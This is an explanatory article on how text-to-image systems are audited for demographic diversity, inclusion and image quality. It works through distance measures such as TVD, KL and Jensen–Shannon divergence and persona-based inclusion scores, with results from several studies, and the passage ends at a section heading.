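# Scoring diversity, inclusion and quality in text-to-image systems with automated and human annotators

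## What is measured, and how an audit is set up

A text-to-image system produces images from a written prompt. A prompt such as "a photo face of a doctor" gives no gender, race or age, yet any face the system draws will appear to have all three. Over many images, these unrequested details form a pattern. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, generated more than a thousand images of "a doctor" with Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, and an automated classifier labelled 90.7% of them male. For "a nurse", the figure was 5.4%. The pattern may not match the real workforce. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025) compared specialty doctors from two image generators with workforce data from NHS England and found that 82% of the generated doctors were male, against 47% of the real ones.

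Systems also differ from one another. In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) prompted four systems in mid-2025 for images of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff, naming only the job. On average, 68.5% of the people looked male and 68.0% looked white. But when asked for an anaesthesia technician, Leonardo AI produced women 95% of the time, while DALL·E 3 produced men 86% of the time.

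To audit a text-to-image system, researchers generate many images, label the people in them and turn the labels into scores. They measure representativity fairness, which means showing social groups in fair proportion, with fair variety within each group and equal image quality across groups. Yamani and Baslyman (2024), of King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, set out a complete audit procedure and tried it on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

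Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, random noise is added to pictures step by step until nothing recognisable is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with a new seed. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a single picture. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran each of four prompts, among them "a person, photorealistic", 400 times on each of two commercial systems. On both systems, over 96% of the people generated were white. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image favoured women, while GPT Image 1.5 favoured men.

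### Perceived attributes

The sensitive attribute is the social category being audited, such as race, gender or age. An auditor could in principle ask a real person in a photograph how they identify, but a generated person is fictional and, as Yamani and Baslyman acknowledge, there is no ground truth to check a label against. An audit can therefore record only a perceived attribute, the category that a viewer or a model assigns. For example, Beldagli and colleagues had two anaesthesiologists note each figure's "apparent" sex from looks and clothing, with "unclear" as an option.

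People do not always agree on the race of a person in a generated image. For *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team sorted 300 generated images by race. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement. Calling a classifier "accurate" on generated faces therefore means that it agrees with someone's impression of them.

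Some attributes hardly show in a picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 types of stereotype and asked vision-language judges (models that answer written questions about an image) which of two contrasted attributes each image showed. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the images whose prompts left the attribute open. An audit of one of these attributes could find no skew simply because the attribute is often not visible.

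### Three measures and two kinds of prompt

Yamani and Baslyman score three things, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | Question | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Who appears when nobody has specified a group? | Neutral: "a photo face of a doctor" |
| Inclusion | Does a user find someone like themselves, shown in the role they asked for? | Attribute-specified: "a photo face of an Indian doctor" |
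| Quality | Does the system draw every group equally well? | Attribute-specified, as for inclusion |

Measuring diversity requires neutral prompts, which leave the sensitive attribute unstated. If an auditor requests equal numbers of Asian, Black and Indian doctors and gets them, the equal shares come from the auditor's prompts.

Neutral prompts work less well for measuring inclusion and quality, because they yield too few people from the rarer groups to judge. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and their classifier labelled 0.7% of the people Indian. That is about 56 pictures across 80 combinations of model and occupation, too few to tell whether Indian women appear in a given job or whether Indian faces are deformed more often than others. With attribute-specified prompts, which name the group,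 an auditor can generate as many pictures of it as needed. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*, a study of early DALL-E images, used both kinds of prompt, starting with plain terms such as "doctor" and then adding identifiers, as in "Black doctor" or "female nurse".

There is good evidence that the two kinds of prompt reveal different behaviour. Dai and colleagues wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene neutrally, with a stereotypical attribute, and with the attribute that contradicts the stereotype. They measured how often Qwen-Image produced the stereotype from the neutral prompt and whether it followed the explicit requests. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, requests that agreed with it succeeded 97% of the time and requests that contradicted it succeeded 54%. The stereotype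 appeared anyway in 31% of the images for contradicting requests. For the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation", every sampled image showed a man.

Dai and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so the percentages do not describe prompts in general. They still show that users cannot always get what they want by asking for it, which means that a skewed default cannot be assumed to do little harm on that basis.

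### Where the measures come from

The distinction between diversity and inclusion predates image generators. In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) studied systems such as search engines, which answer a query by selecting a few items from a larger pool. They proposed scoring the selected set as a whole and distinguished three ideas that earlier work had often conflated.

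Heterogeneity is variety of any kind. A page of doctors photographed against different backgrounds is heterogeneous even if every doctor is a white man. Diversity is variety in the people shown, measured on characteristics that carry differences in social power, such as gender and race. It rises as the set comes closer to a target distribution over those characteristics. Inclusion concerns a particular user and grows with "better alignment between a user and the options relevant to them". Mitchell and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for "best hairstyles 2019" and finds people with hair like theirs without having added any description of themselves. Their example outside computing is a building that gives wheelchair users movement options similar to everyone else's.

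A set of images can be diverse without being inclusive. One example is a set for "construction worker" that contains several genders and skin colours. The men appear on realistic, modern building sites, while the women and people of other genders appear as historical nostalgia, toys or clip art, or stand by passively. Counting genders would show diversity, but a woman looking for a picture of someone like her doing the job would not find one.

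Ordinary viewers seem to draw the same distinction between diversity and inclusion only in part. Mitchell and colleagues assembled sets of stock photographs for eight occupations, making each set diverse, inclusive, both or neither by their own definitions, and asked online workers to compare the sets in pairs. In the 491 valid responses, workers rated the inclusive but non-diverse sets as more inclusive than diverse, as intended. They also rated the diverse but non-inclusive sets as more inclusive than diverse, by a smaller margin, which is the reverse of the expected result. Men tended to rate these diverse but non-inclusive sets as more inclusive than diverse, while women rated them as about equally diverse and inclusive.

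Yamani and Baslyman apply the scheme to text-to-image systems by treating generated images as a selection from everything the system could have drawn. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a search engine that shows no Indian doctors may have thousands of them in its index, whereas an image generator may be unable to draw one convincingly. Scoring quality, which Mitchell and colleagues did not do, captures part of this difference.

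Inclusion also means something different in Yamani and Baslyman's later framework. The person searching for hairstyles had not described themselves, but Yamani and Baslyman put the user's race in the prompt, then check whether the results vary enough in age and gender to include that user. If an Indian woman types "doctor" and sees only white men, Mitchell and colleagues would count that as a failure of inclusion towards her. In the later framework, it lowers the diversity score but does not affect the inclusion score.

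### The audit step by step

Before generating any images, the auditor chooses the words to put in the prompts, the sensitive attribute and its categories, the other attributes that should vary within each group, and the system to test. The auditor also sets minimum scores for diversity and inclusion, and a parity tolerance (epsilon), which is the largest gap allowed between one group's score and the average across groups.

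Yamani and Baslyman chose occupations for the prompts and race as the sensitive attribute, with six categories: Asian, Black, Caucasian, Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern. Gupta and Brown report results in essentially the same six. Both teams labelled faces with DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis library, which probably influenced their choice of categories. Mucher and colleagues used White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and "other", while Beldagli and colleagues recorded only Caucasian or non-Caucasian. Scores from audits with different categories are hard to compare.

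An audit's results depend on how a neutral prompt is worded and how many people it requests. Gupta and Brown tried five gender-neutral phrasings for each occupation, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 the share of men varied between phrasings with an average standard deviation of 12 percentage points. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 with prompts drawn from university course material. All 64 of GPT Image 2's pictures of a lone person programming showed a man, but its pictures of groups showed no significant preference for men, so an audit that used only group scenes would have missed the skew.

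Yamani and Baslyman kept their prompts simple and asked for one worker at a time. They generated images for 22 occupations in two phrasings, then limited the analysis to the "photo face of" phrasing, which gave clearer pictures, and to six occupations: doctor, cashier, baker, secretary, software developer and lawyer. The selection mixes high-paid with low-paid jobs and mostly male with mostly female ones. The image counts follow from the design:

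- Neutral prompts: 6 occupations × 19 seeds × 5 images per seed = 570 images.
- Attribute-specified prompts: 6 occupations × 6 races × 3 seeds × 5 images per seed = 540 images.

The framework calls for the same seeds for every race, so that a difference between, say, the Black and Latino bakers cannot come from the starting noise. The number of images limits the precision of the results. Each occupation has 95 neutral images, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way if the images are independent. Each pairing of race and occupation has 15 images, which raises the margin to about 25 points. Averages over all six occupations use 90 images per race, so they are more reliable than the result for a single pairing, such as Middle Eastern secretaries.

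Labelling comes next, and the framework allows three ways of doing it. In human-based labelling, people judge the images, and for some measures those people should come from the group shown. In model-based labelling, an automated annotator, such as a face classifier or a captioning model, labels the images. In human-in-the-loop labelling, a person supplies the labels or corrects a model's, and software does the rest of the scoring. These categories overlap in practice. For diversity, Yamani and Baslyman's "human annotation" meant reviewing DeepFace's labels and correcting the faulty ones, so their human and model results were not fully independent.

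Scoring then turns labels into numbers. The diversity score compares the mix of races in the neutral images with a reference distribution, here one sixth for each race. The inclusion score combines how well the images match personas, which are simulated users with a stated age and gender, and how relevant the images are to the occupation. For quality, the annotator rates how photorealistic each image is.

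The auditor checks diversity first because Yamani and Baslyman regard it as a necessary condition for studying inclusion. If a system falls below the diversity threshold, it counts as biased without further tests. Otherwise, it must next reach the inclusion threshold for every group separately. Last, the auditor checks that no group's inclusion or quality score differs from the average by more than the parity tolerance. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed the diversity check, and Yamani and Baslyman applied the remaining checks only for illustration.

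## Diversity: comparing the groups shown with a reference distribution

Once an annotator has labelled the people in a set of images, the auditor can calculate the percentage in each group, such as Black or Indian. A diversity score summarises in one number how these percentages compare with a reference distribution. Yamani and Baslyman use a reference of one sixth for each race. An auditor could choose another reference, such as a country's workforce, and still use the distances below.

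### Two distances, worked by hand

Call the observed shares P and the reference shares Q. Total variation distance (TVD) adds up the gaps between them, ignoring the sign, and halves the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The sum runs over every group a. It is halved because an extra image in one group leaves another group one short, so each mismatch would otherwise be counted twice. The result is the fraction of images that would have to show someone from a different group for the output to match the reference.

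KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) works with ratios instead of gaps:

KL = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Groups with more than their reference share add to the total, and groups with less subtract from it. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a system draws white people 70% of the time and each of the other five races 6% of the time.

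| | White | Each of the other five | Total over six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share P | 0.700 | 0.060 | 1 |
| Reference share Q | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Gap, ignoring sign | 0.533 | 0.107 | 1.067 |
| P × ln(P/Q) | 1.005 | −0.061 | 0.698 |

Half of 1.067 gives a TVD of 0.533, so just over half the images would have to change to match the reference distribution. The KL divergence is 0.698, which must be converted before it can be interpreted as directly.

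Yamani and Baslyman report both TVD and KL because earlier work found that one metric was not enough, and they describe TVD as more sensitive to minor differences. This is true when a system is nearly balanced. If one race has 20% of the images and the other five have 16% each, TVD is 0.033 and KL is 0.004. Near balance, doubling each group's gap from an equal share doubles TVD but roughly quadruples KL.

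### A misprint in the published formula

Both distances are zero for a balanced system, whereas a diversity score should be high for one. For TVD, Yamani and Baslyman subtract the distance from 1. For KL, they first calculate exp(−KL), which always lies between 0 and 1, and then subtract that from 1 as well:

Diversity score, as printed = 1 − exp(−KL)

The subtraction must be a mistake. The quantity exp(−KL) is already 1 for a perfectly balanced system, where KL is 0, and it falls as the output moves away from the reference. Subtracting it from 1 reverses the scale, so a perfectly balanced system would score 0 and a system that drew only one race would get the highest possible score.

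The published scores cannot have come from this formula. With six equal reference shares, KL is largest when every image shows the same race, where it equals ln 6, or 1.79. Since exp(−1.79) is 1/6, the printed formula can never give more than 5/6, or 0.833, but the published score for cashiers is 0.879. With human-corrected labels, the KL-based scores also rank all six occupations in the same order as 1 − TVD. That fits exp(−KL), which usually rises and falls with 1 − TVD, whereas the printed formula would roughly reverse the order. The published scores must therefore be exp(−KL), which is what "diversity score" means below.

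Someone checking the formula on the 70% example could easily miss the problem, because exp(−0.698) is 0.498 and the printed version gives 0.502.

### The effective number of groups

The score becomes easier to interpret once it is written in terms of entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

H = −Σ P(a) × ln P(a)

Entropy is 0 when every image shows the same group, and ln n when n groups are equally common. If the reference gives each of n groups a share of 1/n, then P/Q is n × P, and so:

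KL = Σ P(a) × ln[n × P(a)] = ln n − H

exp(−KL) = exp(H) / n

The effective number of groups, exp(H), is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy as the observed mix. The diversity score is exp(H) divided by the number of categories. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a paper on rewriting prompts to make images more diverse, gives the same derivation and reports the effective number of groups for several recent systems.

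In the 70% example, the effective number is 0.498 × 6, or about 3. By this measure, the system has as much racial variety as one that draws only three of the six races, each equally often. The lowest possible score is 1/6, for a system that draws only one race.

Yamani and Baslyman give Stable Diffusion 2.1 an overall score of 0.63 based on human-corrected labels, but they quote 0.65 in their verdict, the score from the uncorrected automated labels. The two scores correspond to 3.8 and 3.9 effective races out of six, both below the 0.70 threshold, which corresponds to 4.2.

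The scores vary widely by occupation. They are based on human-corrected labels and exclude 38 of the 570 images, in which the reviewer found either no face or a face of too poor quality to assign to a race.

| Occupation | Diversity score | Effective number of races (of 6) | 1 − TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 0.879 | 5.3 | 0.764 |
| Lawyer | 0.817 | 4.9 | 0.730 |
| Baker | 0.635 | 3.8 | 0.622 |
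| Doctor | 0.560 | 3.4 | 0.578 |
| Secretary | 0.492 | 3.0 | 0.536 |
| Software developer | 0.453 | 2.7 | 0.473 |

Scored on their own, cashiers and lawyers would pass the threshold and the other four occupations would fail. Yamani and Baslyman found that white faces were over-represented, especially among secretaries and software developers, but the scores alone could not have shown which group was over-represented. With equal reference shares, a system that drew 70% Indian people and 6% people from each of the other races would also score 0.498. An audit therefore needs to publish each group's share of the images along with the score.

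### Why the number of categories matters

The lowest possible score is 1/n, where n is the number of categories the auditor uses. A system that draws only men scores 0.5 when the auditor uses two genders, and a system that draws only white people scores 0.167 when the auditor uses six races.

The 8,000 images that Gupta and Brown generated with Stable Diffusion show how this can mislead. Men made up 76.4% of the people, for a gender score of 0.86. By race, the people were 59.1% white, about 16% Asian, 9.7% Black, 8.9% Middle Eastern, 6.0% Latino and 0.7% Indian, for a score of 0.58, or 3.5 effective races. Much of the difference between the two scores comes from the scale. Rescaling both so that showing a single group scores 0 gives 0.73 for gender and 0.50 for race.

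Merging categories can raise a score even when the images stay the same. If the auditor in the 70% example records only "white" and "non-white" and compares the result with equal shares, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.92 because white people's fair share has risen from one sixth to one half. If the auditor had kept one sixth for white and five sixths for non-white, the score would have stayed at 0.50. Yamani and Baslyman acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could have reached their threshold with these two categories.

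Viewers, however, may be unable to tell narrow categories apart. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to judge the race of 300 generated faces whose prompts had named one of six races. The raters' answers matched the prompt for 96% of Asian, 97% of Black and 89% of white faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and Latino faces Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino. Wei and colleagues had merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into "Others" because their automated classifier did worse on Indian and Latino faces, and the raters' answers supported that choice. Yamani and Baslyman's score keeps all three groups separate, so half of its categories depend on distinctions that these raters struggled to make.

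### Averaging scores or pooling images

An audit of several occupations can get an overall score by averaging the scores for each occupation or by pooling all the images and scoring them once. Pooling usually makes a system look more balanced, because a surplus of men in one job offsets a surplus of women in another.

With two genders and equal reference shares, TVD is the distance between the male share and 50%. Gupta and Brown calculate this distance for each of 20 occupations and call it the stereotype score. Each version of Stable Diffusion produced 2,000 images.

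| Stable Diffusion version | Men in pooled images | Distance from 50%, pooled | Average distance over 20 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.0 points | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.3 points | 31.5 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.0 points | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.1 points | 29.1 points |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is clearly the most balanced version on the pooled figures, but it is no better than version 1.5 on the averages. In ten jobs that women have historically dominated, such as nurse and librarian, 45.2% of the people 3 Medium drew were men, compared with 65.5% for XL. But 98% of the pilots it drew were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. So part of the pooled improvement came from showing more women in jobs already associated with women.

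That is not necessarily a bad change, since a system can move closer to the actual workforce without moving closer to equal shares in each job. Gupta and Brown also compared the images with US workforce data, and the average shortfall of women fell from 31.2 percentage points in XL to 20.4 in 3 Medium. Social workers had been an extreme case in version 2.1, where only 22% of those shown were women, compared with 82% in the US data.

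Someone who types "pilot" sees only pilots, so scores for individual prompts reflect what users will get better than a score pooled across 20 occupations. Yamani and Baslyman do not explain how they combined their six occupations. Their overall 1 − TVD of 0.65 is higher than the 0.62 that averaging would give, which suggests that they pooled the images.

Gupta and Brown's figures depend on automated gender labels from DeepFace. One of the two researchers checked 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels. With so few images, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. That is accurate enough to show that men dominate overall, but it leaves doubt about jobs near an even split. Gupta and Brown treat 16 of their 80 job-model combinations as only indicative, because sampling error alone could put them on either side of 50%. The check did not cover race, so the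 racial shares above are less certain.

### Errors from small samples

A KL divergence calculated from a sample is too high on average. Even a perfectly balanced system produces slightly uneven group counts by chance, and any unevenness counts as distance from the reference. With n groups and N images, the average excess is approximately (n − 1) / (2N).

Yamani and Baslyman generated 95 neutral images per occupation, so for six races the excess is 5/190, or 0.026. A balanced system would score about 0.97 on average, and one with a true score of 0.70 would score about 0.68 and usually fail. With 15 images, the balanced system would average only about 0.84. 1 − TVD is affected more, averaging about 0.91 for a balanced system with 95 images.

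Random variation is a bigger problem than this bias. If the system in the 70% example produced 95 independent images, its score would fall between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of audits. Chance could easily explain the gap between secretaries (0.492) and software developers (0.453), but the gap between cashiers (0.879) and software developers is far too large for that.

The same caution applies to the effect of prompt wording, because some of the apparent sensitivity is noise. In Gupta and Brown's results, the average standard deviation of the male share between wordings rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in 3 Medium. But they had 20 images per wording, and samples of that size would vary with a standard deviation of about 9 points even if the true share of men were 77% for every wording.

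### How recent systems score

*KG-FairDiff* covers a wider range of recent systems. Its benchmark has 50 occupations with two prompts each, one asking for an image of the occupation and the other for a close-up of a smiling group. Each prompt produced ten images, and the automated classifier FairFace labelled the faces. The table gives the effective numbers before any prompt rewriting.

| System | Genders (of 2) | Races (of 7) | Age groups (of 9) | Combinations (of 126) |
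|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 1.98 | 3.97 | 3.25 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.99 | 3.73 | 2.24 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.99 | 3.55 | 3.97 | 20.2 |
| SD Lightning | 1.98 | 3.38 | 3.64 | 19.6 |
| Zimage | 1.99 | 2.82 | 2.83 | 10.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.99 | 2.21 | 1.60 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 3.44 | 6.7 |

*KG-FairDiff* also lists an eighth system, GPT-5-image, but its figures match those for GPT-Image-1 in every column, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

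None of these systems comes close to equal shares of the seven races. The best race score is 0.57, for GPT-Image-1, and the worst is 0.22, for Qwen-VL-2512. Gender is almost perfectly balanced when all prompts are pooled, but much less so within single prompts. Zimage's pooled share of men was only 4 points away from 50%, while its average distance for a single prompt was 32 points, equivalent to a split of 82 to 18. Gemini 3 Pro had a pooled distance of 1 point and an average of 23. With ten faces per prompt, even a perfectly even system would have an average distance of about 12 points, so chance explains some of these distances but not Zimage's 32. Zimage mostly draws men and women in different jobs.

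Rewriting the prompts raised the effective number of races for the four systems that started lowest and reduced it for the three that started highest. For example, it fell from 3.97 to 3.52 for GPT-Image-1.

The choice of prompts also makes a large difference. Balestri gave Gemini Flash 2.5 Image prompts such as "a person, photorealistic", and over 96% of the people shown were white, which amounts to at most 1.3 effective races out of seven. The occupation prompts in *KG-FairDiff* gave 3.7 for what appears to be the same system.

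### Single attributes and combinations

A system can score well on gender and race separately and still leave out, say, older Black women. To detect this, an auditor can treat every combination of attributes as its own group and calculate the score as before. If the attributes were independent, their effective numbers would multiply. For Gemini 3 Pro, this would give 1.99 × 3.55 × 3.97, or about 28 combinations. The actual figure is 20, because certain genders, races and ages tend to appear together.

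*ITI-GEN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported KL divergences for an early version of Stable Diffusion, using attributes with two categories each. The results correspond to 1.4 effective genders and 1.1 effective age groups, each out of two. For gender, age, glasses and smiling combined, the system had 3.9 effective combinations out of 16.

In the most detailed recent study of combinations, Wei and colleagues tested eight open models, four from Western groups and four from Chinese ones, with the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing." Each model produced 1,000 faces from this prompt and another 1,000 for each of six emotions, or 56,000 in total. They labeled the faces with FairFace and used the world population as the reference distribution.

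Age was skewed in every model, and people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight. Three models drew white people more than 80% of the time, although white people make up about 11% of the world's population. Wei and colleagues also divided the faces into 24 combinations of gender, race and age. On average, 16.5 of these combinations had fewer than 10 faces out of 1,000 per model.

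The researchers looked closely at young Black women. If gender, race and age were independent, this group would make up 5.27% of the world population, counting everyone under 40 as young. On average, the models depicted young Black women 1.3% of the time. Four models never did, and Wan2.1 exceeded the reference at 6.4%.

The four models that drew no young Black women drew almost no Black people, so an audit of race alone would have revealed the problem. Wei and colleagues report that three other models drew fewer young Black women than their own shares of young people, women and Black people would predict. The evidence is strong for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which drew 6 such faces when 23 would be expected if age, gender and race were independent. The differences for FLUX (19 against 25 expected) and Qwen-Image (17 against 21) are small enough to be chance.

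Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the demographics of the people shown. With "disgusted", the average share of white faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4% and that of Asian faces fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. With "angry", the share of people aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, mostly offset by an increase in people aged 40 to 59. Prompt language also affected one model, Kolors, which showed women 46.2% of the time when prompted in English but 0.3% of the time with an equally neutral prompt in Chinese. Scored only on English prompts, Kolors would have received nearly full marks for gender diversity, even though users prompting in Chinese would have seen almost no women.

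### Other ways to measure the distance

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Yamani and Baslyman put the observed shares first, so a group that never appears contributes zero to the sum, and the total cannot exceed ln n. Wei and colleagues put the reference first, which makes the divergence infinite if any group in the reference is missing from the images. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number and returns a very large result.

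In their age results, SANA drew nobody over 40 and had a KL divergence of 13.69, while Kolors drew a few older people and had 1.09. Their TVDs were almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.56. Putting the reference distribution first in the KL divergence helps detect missing groups, but the result can depend on a few images. For FLUX, the estimated KL divergence for age was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 4.44.

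Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It takes the midpoint between the observed and reference distributions, M = ½(P + Q), and averages the KL divergence of each from that midpoint:

JS = ½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M)

The result is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it is always finite. For the 70% example it is 0.154. Its maximum is ln 2 (0.693) with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so auditors have to state which base they use. Wei and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but their gender figures match natural logarithms. One of their figures for combined attributes, 0.90 for angry faces from the model Hunyuan, is possible only in base 2. The gender and combined-attribute figures are therefore not comparable.

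They also used this measure to test whether Western and Chinese models differ. The divergence between the average Western and average Chinese gender distributions was 0.006, whereas pairs of Western models differed by 0.30 on average and pairs of Chinese models by 0.13. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's region matters far less than the individual model. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first figure compares group averages while the other two compare individual models. Averaging cancels extremes such as those among the Western models, where SANA drew 95% women and Proteus drew 3%. Comparing each Western model with each Chinese one would be a fairer test.

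All the measures so far treat every pair of categories as equally different. This makes sense for race, but not for ordered categories such as age bands or skin tones, where drawing a neighbouring category is a smaller error than drawing one from the far end of the scale. Earth mover's distance takes the order into account. If the observed shares are piles of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape them into the reference distribution, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels.

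The Monk scale has ten skin tones from light to dark, and in this example the reference gives each an equal share. One system draws only the two middle tones, half each, and another draws only the two lightest, also half each. Both have a TVD of 0.8 and a diversity score of 0.2. The earth mover's distance is 2 steps for the first system and 4 for the second, because the lightest tones are further, on average, from the rest of the scale.

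In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2024) used both Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance to study DALL-E 3. They asked it to illustrate 200 invented news headlines about career success, none of which mentioned gender or race. All but three of the pictures showed a man, and about 90% of the men were white. They then tried prompts that listed nine races and measured how far the results were from equal shares. Earth mover's distance adds little for race. Races have no natural order, so any ranking of the distances between them would be arbitrary, and if all the distances are set to 1, the measure equals TVD.

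A set of images can score almost perfectly for racial diversity and still show a narrow range of skin tones. Bonna and colleagues built a procedure that counts the races drawn so far and stops offering a race once it has reached its quota. In a test with 50 images, all nine races appeared in nearly equal numbers, but the skin tones were all medium brown. Even when the researchers asked mainly for light skin, DALL-E 3 did not produce the four palest shades. The procedure would have been more useful for balancing skin tone than race. Zhang and colleagues measured skin tone instead of race, partly because skin tone is easier to infer from pixels, whereas race is a social concept and skin tone varies widely within each racial group.

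An auditor can also measure diversity without assigning each person to a category in advance, as the influential early audit *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) did. According to Yamani and Baslyman, its method converts each image into a list of numbers representing its visual content, groups similar images into clusters, and relates the clusters to markers of gender and race. The diversity score is the entropy of the clusters, with higher entropy meaning more variety.

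This avoids forcing an ambiguous face into one of six categories. But clusters can also form around clothing, lighting or background, and the entropy would then partly measure variety unrelated to the people shown. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of clusters, just as the lowest diversity score depends on the number of categories, so results from different sets of clusters are not comparable either.

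## Inclusion: whether a user finds someone like themselves

Unlike a diversity score, an inclusion score depends on who is looking at the images. A set of pictures of doctors may include a good match for a young man and none for a woman of 60.

### Relevance times representativeness

Mitchell and colleagues score each item in an image, such as a person, on two scales. Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the item answers the query. Representativeness runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the item fits the user on one attribute, such as gender or hair type. Their general definition leaves open how to combine the two, but in their worked example they multiply them:

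Inclusion = relevance × representativeness

A score near 1 means the user has found someone like themselves, a score near 0 means they have little in common with anyone shown, and a score near −1 means they find the image stereotypical. Because of the multiplication, a picture of someone exactly like the user scores 0 if it is irrelevant to the query.

Software can check whether two people have the same gender, but it cannot easily detect when a match is unwelcome. Mitchell and colleagues leave that judgement to the viewer. Suppose a woman searches for work clothes and all the women's items are pink. The results suit her if she likes pink, but otherwise they reinforce a stereotype about women. The only formula they give for negative scores is for unflattering queries such as "jerks", where resembling the user lowers an image's score.

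### Three ways to combine scores

A user has several attributes and sees several images, so an auditor needs a rule for combining many scores into one. Mitchell and colleagues take three rules from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the interests of many people into one decision. The utilitarian rule takes the ordinary mean. The egalitarian rule takes the lowest score, which gives priority to the attribute the images represent worst. The Nash rule takes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A single low score lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean, and a single zero makes it zero.

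In one example, a 70-year-old woman with type 6 skin, the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale, searches for "scientist". The system must choose two of three equally relevant images to show her.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person shown | Woman, 31, skin type 5 | Woman, 23, skin type 4 | Woman, 47, skin type 3 |
| Gender score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skin score | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
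| Age score | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The three rules give each possible pair these scores:

| Rule | Images 1 and 2 | Images 1 and 3 | Images 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 | **0.79** | 0.75 |
| Minimum | **0.53** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.75 | **0.76** | 0.72 |

The mean and the geometric mean select images 1 and 3, because the woman in image 3 is closest to the user in age. The minimum selects images 1 and 2 instead, because image 3 has a skin score of 0.50.

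The mean and the geometric mean can also rank people differently. For example, when the options are a 70-year-old man with type 6 skin and a 20-year-old woman with type 2 skin, the man scores 0, 1 and 1 for gender, skin and age, and the woman scores 1, 0.33 and 0.50. The man has the higher mean, 0.67 to 0.61, but the woman has the higher geometric mean, 0.55 to 0.

### Testing images against personas

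Yamani and Baslyman replace the single user with thousands of personas. The prompts already name the race, so the personas differ only in age and gender. For each combination of race and occupation, such as Indian bakers, the procedure is as follows:

1. An annotator labels the apparent age and gender of the person in each of the 15 images.
2. Software creates 5,000 personas. Each has an age between 15 and 65, with every age equally likely, and is male or female with equal probability.
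3. For each persona, the software picks five of the images at random.
4. Each of the five gets a gender score, which is 1 if the gender matches and 0 if it does not, and an age score: 1 − (difference in age / 50).
5. The software takes the geometric mean of the two, √(gender score × age score).
6. It keeps the best of the five results. Averaging over all the personas gives what can be called the persona score.

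In the automated version, DeepFace estimated ages and an image-captioning model identified gender. If the caption contained no word such as "woman" or "boy", DeepFace identified gender too. In the human-corrected version, a reviewer checked these labels and changed an age only if it seemed wrong by more than five years.

The age score is lenient. If the best match for a 60-year-old woman is a 25-year-old woman, the age score is 0.30, but the square root raises the result to 0.55. A set of men and women all aged 25 to 40 would have a persona score of nearly 0.9, even though half of the personas are over 40. Yamani and Baslyman found that most people in their images were in this age range. When they drew the personas' ages from a normal distribution instead, which makes extreme ages rarer, inclusion scores rose by only about 0.02.

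Because the test keeps the best of five images, the score depends much more on whether a group appears than on its share of the set. If a set has 14 men and one woman, she appears in a third of the draws, and the persona score is about 0.6. With three women, it is about 0.75. This scoring is reasonable for a user who needs one suitable picture for a presentation, but less suitable for judging what the whole set suggests about who does the job.

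### How a set without women can pass

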